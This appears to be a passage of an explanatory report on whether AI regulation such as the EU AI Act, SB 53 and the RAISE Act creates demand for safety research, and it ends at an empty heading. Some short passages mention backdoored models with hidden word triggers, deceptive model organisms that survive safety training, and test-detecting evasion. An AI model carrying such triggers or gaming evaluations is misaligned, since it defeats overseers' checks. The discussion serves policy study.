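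*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a way to create demand for better methods of regulating AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and require every car company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete for customers on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they didn't achieve the government's outcome, so they would have a reason to invest in better tools for monitoring AI.

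Clark and Hadfield call a market incentive "the only way" to get robust and lasting investment in such tools. They note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total.

Papers about these monitoring tools would mostly count as safety research under ETO's definition, but a private regulator that earns its income from its tools may not want to publish how they work. It also may not invest much in them. *Vigilant Incentives help Regulatory Markets* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that how much private regulators invest depends on how governments pay them. It recommends paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

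Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make a milder version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggest that governments could "drive demand for AI assurance" (checks that a system can be trusted) by changing what they require of the high-stakes systems they buy. This would affect only companies that want to sell to governments, but it wouldn't need a general AI law.

### The five premises

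All these proposals predict more research or more investment in it. To get from a legal requirement to a larger share of useful safety research, one needs five premises:

1. Regulators require properties such as robustness and interpretability.
2. Existing methods cannot supply those properties, so compliance needs new research.
3. Firms respond by paying for that research.
4. Researchers who publish follow the money and attention.
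5. What they produce is safety research that reduces risk.

The first premise is false if regulators ask for documents about a system without requiring the system itself to be robust or interpretable. They may have little choice but to do this. Russell told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* argues that lawmakers could impose procedural requirements even if current safety evaluations were worthless. One such requirement, a duty to test a model before release, may be sensible, but a company can comply by running existing tests, even if the model does badly on them. A law that requires robustness also has to say how much, and Anderljung and colleagues think governments should issue guidance on what robustness means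 in practice.

There is good evidence that existing methods fall short of what most people mean by robustness and interpretability. Bengio and colleagues list both among the problems that need breakthroughs. Larger models are more robust in some ways but no better or even worse in others, and they are harder to interpret. Russell's research group showed that an average Go player could beat programs rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style.

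However, the second premise is about what the law demands, which may be much less than this. If a regulator accepts a list of the factors behind a loan decision as an explanation, a bank can use an existing method without doing any research. A requirement can also be too difficult. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never defame anyone, and if companies see no prospect of a proof, they may withdraw the product instead of funding research. Russell accepts this outcome, and told the Senate "so be it" if a provider can't show that its system meets the criteria. The requirement therefore has to be beyond existing methods but within reach of research that a company would pay for.

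Whether firms pay for research to avoid fines depends on how else they could reduce the risk. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion and a one-in-ten chance each year of being fined 10 per cent of it. The expected fine is $100 million, so it would be worth spending $80 million on research that removed the risk. But if a $5 million filter removed nine-tenths of the risk, the company would buy the filter, and the remaining expected fine of $10 million wouldn't justify the research. If regulators also took offenders' products off the market, costing them a year's revenue, the expected loss after buying the filter would be $110 million, and the research would be worthwhile again. Russell's severe penalties therefore make the third premise more plausible.

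Companies could also spend the money on evading the rule. Clark and Hadfield expect AI companies to face "tremendous commercial incentives" to minimise the effect of regulation. They recall that car manufacturers developed software that could detect an emissions test and adjust the engine to pass it. Regulation prompted that research, but the research made the cars' emissions harder to control.

The effect of regulation also depends on which firm has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) asks whether regulators should target the developers of general-purpose models or the specialists who adapt them for particular uses. If the duty falls on a hospital that uses someone else's model, the hospital can choose another model or abandon the project, but it probably can't do much research on how the model works internally.

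The fourth premise is plausible because, as Brookings describes, researchers consider their chances of getting a grant and the benefits to their reputation. But Brookings also says that researchers have to specialise in ever narrower areas, which limits the alternatives they consider. Someone who has spent ten years on machine translation can't quickly switch to interpretability. The premise would be false if the money mostly went to company staff who don't publish, or if the researchers it attracted were already working on safety. An alignment researcher who moves to explaining credit decisions leaves the safety share unchanged under a broad definition and lowers it under a frontier one.

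Publishing more papers that count as safety research may not reduce risk. The research could improve scores on whatever test the regulator uses without making systems safer in other conditions. It could also make models more capable, which Gan notes even legitimate safety research can do. Russell himself calls his rules necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The safety share could rise even if this last premise were false, because a count of papers doesn't measure how much risk they reduce. It could also rise even if the first three premises were false, since a philanthropist, for instance, could pay for the research.

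### Demand from rules and direct funding

The argument for grants doesn't depend on the first three premises. If a government pays a university to study interpretability, no law has to require the work and no company has to choose research over a cheaper response. The money still has to attract researchers, and their work has to reduce risk. Evidence that grants lead to more safety papers therefore supports the premise that funding attracts researchers, but it doesn't show whether companies would respond to a law by funding research.

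Bengio and colleagues' proposal is also about direct funding. They propose that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and suggest that governments could add prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a government or other buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a specification. This creates demand for new methods, but a company that doesn't want the money can ignore the offer.

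Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to legally require a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. This would be somewhere between a rule and a grant, since it would apply to what companies spend on research, regardless of how safe their systems were. A company couldn't comply by buying a filter or writing a report, so the third premise would be true almost by definition. But it could relabel capability research as safety research, and Gan says an enforcer would find it harder to tell those two apart than to distinguish training a model from serving customers.

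Companies can also make such commitments voluntarily. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Such a pledge is direct funding, even if the company makes it partly out of fear of regulation.

Russell asked the Senate for both rules and research funding. He said that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research, and that a new National Science Foundation programme was far too small. His request for funding is consistent with his claim about rules, because companies would mainly pay for research that helped them sell the kind of system they already had. Russell also wants research on other kinds of system, including ones that people could mathematically prove safe. A company that needs a regulator to approve its language model next year has little reason to fund that research.

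AI Frontiers favors incentives over mandates. It argues that as the AI race intensifies, the case for positive incentives gets stronger and the case for traditional regulation gets weaker. It also argues that much about how to make models safe is still unknown. If so, lawmakers would struggle to write detailed safety requirements, but could still pay people to work on safety.

### The opposing position

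Critics of regulation can accept that some companies would fund research to comply with a law and still expect the law to reduce safety research overall. Much of the cost of proving that a model is safe does not depend on how much the model earns. A large developer can afford it, but a start-up, a university or a group that gives its models away may not be able to.

Open models, which anyone can download, would be especially vulnerable. Under Russell's December proposal, every copy of an open model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Developers would find this very hard to guarantee, because anyone with a copy can modify the model. If they stopped releasing open models, academics would lose the models they can examine most freely. A law intended to encourage interpretability research could then leave most of that research to a few companies that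 don't have to publish.

Regulation could also entrench existing methods. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that premature rules could cause "ossification". Once a regulator has approved certain methods, a company that uses them is fairly safe from penalties, while a company that tries something better but unfamiliar takes a legal risk. Researchers would then have little reason to do more than make small improvements to the approved methods. If those methods were poor, the rules would discourage the research that could show this.

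Compliance also takes up the time of the few people who understand safety. McAleese estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. If 100 of them spent half their time preparing documents for regulators, the field would lose about 8 per cent of its research time. Companies could hire replacements, but probably not quickly.

The largest companies might welcome such regulation, since it would also hamper their smaller competitors. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which considers requiring licences for the most powerful models, lists employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its authors, though it notes that being listed doesn't imply agreement with all of it. These companies could afford a licence more easily than most, but their involvement doesn't make licensing a bad idea.

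Supporters of regulation have answers to several of these objections. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. Bengio and colleagues want to protect low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy. Clark and Hadfield would have governments set outcomes and leave the methods open, which should reduce ossification. But Clark and Hadfield admit that competition among the private regulators that are supposed to find better methods will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

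Russell points out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Permits therefore needn't keep newcomers out, but restaurants don't have to solve an open research problem to get theirs.

The critics have a strong case against rules that would make open models impractical, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the few largest developers, which can pay for both compliance and research. Such rules could increase the amount of safety research even if they entrenched those companies, though outsiders might see less of it.

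### How much faster safety research has to grow

Suppose that safety starts with a share *s* of all AI papers, that safety papers grow at a yearly rate *g*, and that all other AI papers grow at a yearly rate *r*. After *n* years,

safety share = *s*(1 + *g*)ⁿ ÷ [*s*(1 + *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*)ⁿ]

The share rises only if safety research grows faster than the rest of AI research. If safety starts at 2 per cent and grows by 40 per cent a year while the rest grows by 25 per cent, its share is about 2.2 per cent after one year and 3.5 per cent after five. The share takes more than six years to double, although the number of safety papers published each year doubles in just over two.

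A rise at this rate wouldn't show that a law had worked. By ETO's figures, the share nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, slightly faster than in the example, before the EU adopted its AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation did apply for most of those years and may have contributed. To credit a new law with a rise, one would have to show that safety research grew faster than it would have without the law.

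The possible effects of a law are easier to compare with numbers of papers. Suppose researchers publish 200,000 AI papers this year, of which 4,000 are about safety:

| What the law does | Growth in safety papers | Growth in other papers | Safety papers in year five | Safety share in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 12,200 | 2.0% |
| Speeds up safety research | 40% | 25% | 21,500 | 3.5% |
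| Speeds up safety research during a boom in applied AI | 40% | 40% | 21,500 | 2.0% |
| Slows all research except safety | 25% | 15% | 12,200 | 3.0% |
| Slows all research equally | 15% | 15% | 8,000 | 2.0% |

All the growth rates are invented. In the second case, the law adds about 9,300 safety papers in the fifth year but raises the share by only 1.5 percentage points. If the law slows all AI research except safety research, the share rises to 3 per cent with no extra safety papers. If the share is still 2 per cent after five years, the law may have added 9,300 safety papers that year, prevented about 4,200, or made no difference.

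## What current laws require, and whether compliance takes new research

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires robustness and transparency, so it is a good test case for the first two premises, that regulators require such properties and that existing methods can't supply them.

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which it identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

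### Transparency and explanation

Article 13 is the main transparency requirement for high-risk systems, and it protects deployers rather than the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state what the system is for, how accurate and robust it was in tests, and which known circumstances could worsen its performance. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable".

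The Act's preamble goes further, calling for designs that let deployers "understand how the AI system works" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 72*). A recital only guides the interpretation of the articles and imposes no duty of its own. Nobody could comply if the phrase meant understanding what a large neural network computes, but it could also mean the kind of understanding most drivers have of how a car works.

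Engineers seem to expect existing methods to be enough for compliance. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, matches explainability techniques to individual clauses of Article 13, though no court has confirmed that these techniques satisfy those clauses.

Under *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's page, people who believe that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant that a model scored her application, that a loan officer reviewed the score, and that two missed payments counted most against her.

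*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 86 of the EU AI Act as mandating explainability for high-risk systems. That is true if explainability means giving people reasons, but the article doesn't require anyone to study the inside of a model. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation contains an equivalent right.

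### Robustness, with qualifications

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no numerical thresholds. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. For example, if a hospital's triage model can't reliably assess an unusual patient, the system could refer the case to a nurse. That may well be the safest solution, but it requires no research on making the model more robust.

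Article 15 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with data poisoning and attacks that extract confidential information. Machine-learning researchers would call resistance to adversarial examples robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses this difference between the law's terms and those of researchers.

The choice of heading could lead companies to treat adversarial examples as one more item in an ordinary security review. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that satisfies the cybersecurity law also counts as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

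Providers must take measures against such attacks only "where appropriate". *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider whose system did badly on these tests could still answer yes, but would have to defend the result as an appropriate level of robustness.

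### How a standard turns "robust" into a test

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle what "appropriate" means. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, its system is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Providers can choose not to follow the standard, but they then have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

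A standard for image classifiers might use a measure called robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = correct answers that survive every permitted alteration ÷ all test images

The standard would have to specify which alterations an attacker may make, for instance by limiting how much any pixel can change. A laboratory usually can't try every permitted alteration, so it runs a program that searches for harmful ones.

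Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 950 out of 1,000 photographs of road signs, and a program then finds alterations that fool it on 300 of those 950. Its measured robust accuracy is 65 per cent. A stronger program might fool it on another 250, which would reduce the figure to 40 per cent. If the pass mark is 60 per cent, whether the classifier passes depends on which program is used to test it.

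The people who write the standard therefore largely decide whether compliance takes research, because they choose the attack and the pass mark. If today's systems can already pass, providers only have to run the test, but they need better methods if the pass mark is just beyond what those systems can reach.

They also have to decide whether a test of behaviour is enough. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, interviewed 36 people, mostly in industry, before the EU adopted the Act. Some thought certifiers should test systems on hidden datasets and needn't understand how the systems work. Others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. The first approach would create work for evaluation researchers, but only the second would create much for interpretability researchers. The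 interviewees also reported that safety engineers generally didn't know about explainability tools, which can't on their own establish that a system is safe.

The European standards are late, and the European Union gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements when it amended the Act in July 2026. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which is about how a company organises its work rather than how robust its systems are.

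### Mathematical limits

No standard could sensibly require perfect robustness. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable under certain assumptions about the data and the classifier. It also cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that most defences published at leading conferences are quickly broken.

Writing about the draft Act, Higham, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, concluded that legal goals such as robustness and explainability are in a well-defined sense "mathematically unachievable". The final version requires an appropriate level of robustness and as much resilience as possible, which a provider can achieve whatever the mathematical limit is. But Higham also wanted lawmakers to define their terms in detail, and the final requirements are achievable partly because the Act leaves them vague.

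Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a similar result about explanations. He treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates a model *f*. The complexity of a function, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If people can understand only functions with a complexity of at most *k*, the best possible explanation still has an error of

ε(*k*) = the smallest error of any *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*

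If *k* is less than *K*(*f*), this error can't be zero, because if *g* matched *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be simple too. Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once.

This rules out a much stronger requirement than the one in Article 86. Rao also shows that explanations can be far simpler if they only have to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. A credit model might use thousands of interacting factors, so a short rule about missed payments would be wrong for some applicants. The rule could still correctly explain why the model turned down a particular applicant and others very similar to her, and the law requires an explanation only of her case.

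### What the delay does to demand

The high-risk requirements were supposed to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. They now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lawmakers fast-tracked the delay, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

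Articles 13 and 15 therefore don't bind anyone yet. Companies complying with them can't have caused the rise in safety's share at the leading conferences up to 2026, although some researchers may have chosen topics in anticipation. The amendment didn't change the date of Article 86, but the right it grants depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

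For many systems, the delay will be longer. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15. If the system is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption may not matter much for systems that developers redesign every few months, but it gives developers of products that change less often a reason to keep an old design.

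The amendment also narrows the scope of the requirements. An AI component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, though the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

More time could in principle help research, because a company with a deadline next month can only use methods that already exist. But companies also need to know what they will have to achieve. If the robustness standard comes out in July 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have about five months to meet it, which is too short for most research projects. The deadline has already been postponed once, so providers may reasonably wonder whether it will be postponed again.

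### A ban that depends on safeguards

One requirement in the same amendment is much closer to Russell's proposal. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to "reliably prevent" it.

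This requirement concerns what a system does, so a provider can't meet it with documents alone. A company can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking one of the Act's bans, compared with 3 per cent for breaking the high-risk requirements. Users keep finding ways around the safeguards on image generators, so no one can currently meet a strict reading of "reliably prevent".

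The preamble softens this by treating measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The examples it lists, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, are all existing methods, so a provider could comply without doing research. But if another company published a better filter, the state of the art would advance, and providers would have to keep up. The ban could therefore create lasting demand for better safeguards, even though it doesn't require any particular company to invent them.

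Open models are the hardest case because anyone who downloads one can switch off a separate filter. The ban applies where someone can get the prohibited output without significant technical modification, so developers of open image models would probably need safeguards inside the model that survive at least casual tampering. Researchers have worked on removing concepts from image generators, but making the removal last is much harder once other people can retrain the model.

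### General-purpose models

The Act has separate requirements for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These have applied since August 2025, and the amendment didn't postpone them. Article 53 mostly requires documents, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must attack the models to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't require interpretability or set a level of robustness.

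A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers should consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They should decide in advance how much risk they would accept, test each model against those limits, usually have independent evaluators test it too, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

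These duties concern the risks covered by the frontier definition of safety. The high-risk requirements mostly apply to hiring tools, medical devices and other systems outside that definition.

### American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, but must follow what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law sets a level of robustness or requires interpretability.

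Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills introduced in 2025 also dealt with outside checks. SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, much as Clark and Hadfield had proposed. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence.

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

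How much research an audit creates depends on what the auditor checks. Checking that a company followed its own framework takes records and interviews, but checking that the model is safe enough is much harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could set out its case as claims, arguments and evidence. The company might claim that a model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, argue that a set of laboratory tasks is a fair substitute for making one, and give the model's results on those tasks as evidence. A government body or an accredited third party would then check whether the case is complete and the evidence genuine.

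Engineers have long made such cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, but Lee and colleagues explain why the old methods don't work well for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards in advance. There is often no correct answer to compare its behaviour with, so evaluators have to argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before. And when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so that earlier evidence no longer applies. Finding better answers to these problems would be safety research, and the answers would be useful for almost every law described here.

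### What no law yet asks for

Testing a model's behaviour can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave normally until it sees a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, far too many to try. A method that could find the trigger by examining the inside of the model would be very valuable.

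Orgad and colleagues describe a central challenge for regulation as determining whether interpretability can support a credible claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms. They call this "largely unsolved" even for models whose weights (the numbers set in training) are public.

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require anyone to prove that dangerous mechanisms are absent from a model. No developer of a large model could meet such a requirement, which looks like the kind of gap that regulation is supposed to fill by creating demand for research.

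The duties that do exist sort roughly as follows:

| What meeting the duty takes | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | Let deployers interpret the output (Article 13) | Providers |
| Existing methods | Explain the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | Deployers |
| Existing methods | Cope with faults, if necessary by using a backup (Article 15) | Providers |
| Documents or audits | State the tested accuracy and robustness (Articles 13 and 15) | Providers |
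| Documents or audits | Evaluate models for systemic risk (Article 55) | Developers of the largest models |
| Documents or audits | Publish a safety framework and report incidents (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers |
| Documents or audits | Annual audits from 2028 (SB 315) | AI developers |
| No known method, on a strict reading | Withstand adversarial examples and other attacks (Article 15) | Providers |
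| No known method, on a strict reading | Reliably prevent banned images (Article 5) | Providers |

The strict reading matters in the last two rows because both duties use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which let a provider comply with imperfect methods. The systemic-risk row could also belong partly in the last group, since today's evaluations meet the legal wording but are weak evidence that a model is safe.

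### Which research the laws call for

Current laws therefore require robustness, in loose terms, but barely require interpretability. The claim that compliance takes new research is weakest for explanations, which existing methods can supply, and strongest for safeguards against misuse.

Research on evaluation and auditing stands to gain the most. Article 55 requires evaluations, Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and auditors will need something to measure. Research on adversarial robustness and safeguards could also benefit, depending on how strictly regulators read the law and how demanding the standards are.

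Regulation would help interpretability research mainly if auditors found it useful, and for now they have little reason to use it. Orgad and colleagues point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A company that only has to change its model's behavior would sensibly use prompting or further training. Most interpretability methods also require access to a model's weights and internal activity, which outside auditors often don't have. A law that gave auditors this access might help interpretability research more than a right to explanation would.

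A shift towards evaluation might barely raise safety's share of AI research. The Tracker found only 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations from 2019 to 2026. If there had been four times as many, and the number of other papers had stayed the same, safety's share over the period would have risen from 4.2 to 4.5 per cent. Much of the extra work would probably go into system cards and reports to regulators, which the Tracker doesn't count.

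## How regulated firms respond: research, paperwork or withdrawal

A company that faces a new rule can fund research into better ways of complying, hire people to document what it already does, or give up the activity the rule covers. The third premise of the argument for regulatory demand is that companies choose research. Most AI laws are too recent to have left much of a record, so the evidence comes from AI companies' incentives, an experiment on managers, and industries that governments have regulated for decades.

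### What AI companies gain from safety research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They sorted the papers by approach and asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give companies a reason to pursue each one. Here is what they thought about regulation:

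| Approach | Papers | Effect of regulation on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Positive: makes prohibited output, such as advice on committing crimes, less likely |
| Mechanistic interpretability (turning a model's weights into concepts people understand) | 19 | Mixed: could help with explainability rules, but might bring stricter rules sooner |
| Robustness | 10 | Positive: regulators may want strong proof for uses such as surgery and driving |
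| Safety evaluations | 9 | Positive: governments increasingly require them |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak: hard to regulate directly, though liability for accidents could help |
| Honest AI | 3 | Weak: governments are unlikely to require guarantees of honesty soon |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: too speculative to require |
| Unlearning | 2 | Positive: could support a safety case or a request to erase personal data |
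| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave) | 1 | Negative: evidence of danger could lead to new rules or liability |
| Safety of interacting systems | 0 | Weak: unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | None that they knew of |

By this assessment, 52 of the 80 papers are on approaches that regulation rewards. This is weak support for the third premise, because most of those approaches also improve products. Training on human feedback accounts for 31 of the 52, and its largest benefit to companies is a more helpful chatbot. Companies would probably have done most of this research without regulation. The assessments are also the judgements of Delaney and colleagues, who didn't measure how companies respond to each incentive.

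Their most interesting point is that the prospect of regulation could discourage interpretability research. Regulators might want to require driverless cars to ignore pedestrians' age and race when planning for a crash, but a company can't easily prove that its cars do so without better interpretability methods. A company that invents such a method makes the rule possible, so it might prefer not to do the research if it expects the rule to be burdensome.

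In an invented example, a strict rule would cost a company $100 million, and the company thinks that its own success in interpretability research would raise the chance of such a rule from 20 to 60 per cent. Successful research would then add $40 million to its expected costs. But if the rule is coming anyway, and having the method early would cut compliance costs to $30 million, the same research saves $70 million. Delaney and colleagues describe both possibilities. A law that is certain to take effect should therefore encourage interpretability research more than years of debate about whether to pass one.

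Companies have published on interpretability, the second most common approach, despite the fear of stricter rules. But Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 or 19 papers (the study gives both totals), which Delaney and colleagues suggest may have more to do with its values and history than with incentives that apply to all companies.

Liability can discourage research in a similar way. If a company builds a small deceptive model and finds that its usual safety training doesn't remove the deception, it has learned something important about its products, but it has also created a record that a lawyer could use to show it knew about the danger. A company that never ran the experiment would be harder to accuse of negligence.

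Companies have good reason to do research on safety evaluations, but also to do it badly. A company that develops its own tests can fit them to its workflow and use technical knowledge that outsiders lack. But it can also make the tests look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves this, since that firm may win more business if its tests are easy.

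Some of the regulation has changed since 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that had made companies share test results with the government. The European Union's duty to evaluate the largest models now applies, and its Code of Practice lists loss of control as a risk, so control research now has some regulatory value. Delaney and colleagues also thought that explainability rules would probably require significant advances in interpretability, but companies can mostly satisfy the actual rules with existing methods.

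### What managers said they would do

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested how managers react to the prospect of regulation. In August 2019 they surveyed American managers in health care, retail and transport through an online survey company. They received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245 after dropping people who weren't managers, worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees, or hadn't paid attention.

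They randomly divided the managers into five groups of about equal size. The control group read that businesses would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy when they adopted AI. The other groups read about one of four kinds of regulation instead:

- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and what effects these had;
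- the agency that regulates their own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care;
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and for discrimination in hiring;
- California's data privacy law, which was due to take effect in 2020.

The control group also read about safety and transparency, so differences between the groups should be due to the mention of regulation, not of ethical problems.

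All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in the following year, and how they would divide an AI budget among six kinds of spending. The table gives the difference from the control group:

| What managers read about | Processes using AI | Budget share for AI strategy | Budget share for AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55 | +3.0 points | +0.1 points |
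| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 | +2.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4 points | +0.6 points |
| *Average for all managers* | *3.4* | *14.6%* | *22.4%* |

Reading about the general law reduced managers' planned use of AI by about 16 per cent, which is a partial withdrawal. It also shifted their planned spending towards strategy, mostly from training staff and buying software. On a budget of $100,000, strategy would gain about $3,000, while research and development would stay at about $22,000. The reduction in AI use and the shift towards strategy are both statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, as are the reductions in AI use from reading about existing law and privacy law. Managers who read about existing law or privacy law also planned to hire more managers.

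None of the four texts had a significant effect on research and development's share of the budget, or on plans to file AI patents, work with universities and other outside researchers, or introduce new AI products. The estimates are imprecise. For the general law, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of four percentage points in the research share to a rise of four. Even if the share stayed the same, total research spending could rise if the whole budget grew. Among managers who planned to spend at least $10,000, reading about their industry's regulator raised the budget by about 38 per cent, though this result was only borderline significant.

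The effects differed by industry and firm size. Reading about the general law made health-care managers more likely to plan AI patents and retail managers less likely. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the importance of patents in drug discovery, but they estimated 36 such effects (four texts, three industries and three kinds of innovation), so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Most of the fall in planned AI use came from firms with revenue below $10 million.

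All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. Reading about the general law had no clear effect on how they rated transparency, even though the law mainly required disclosure. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that managers respond more readily to problems they can measure, and accidents are easier to count than a lack of transparency.

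The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), presents its main result as a trade-off in which managers care more about ethical issues but intend to adopt less AI.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI developers. The managers stated their intentions in a survey that took about seven minutes. "Research and development" meant creating new AI products or processes, so even a large increase needn't have included any safety research. Most of the managers worked at firms that would use AI rather than build it. Brookings points out that regulation could slow innovation among users while encouraging developers to invest in neglected areas. If hospitals became reluctant to buy diagnostic systems that nobody could explain, their suppliers would have a reason to work on explanations.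 The experiment didn't test whether suppliers would respond this way, but it suggests that a law aimed at users would mostly lead those firms to plan and be cautious.

### What pollution rules produced

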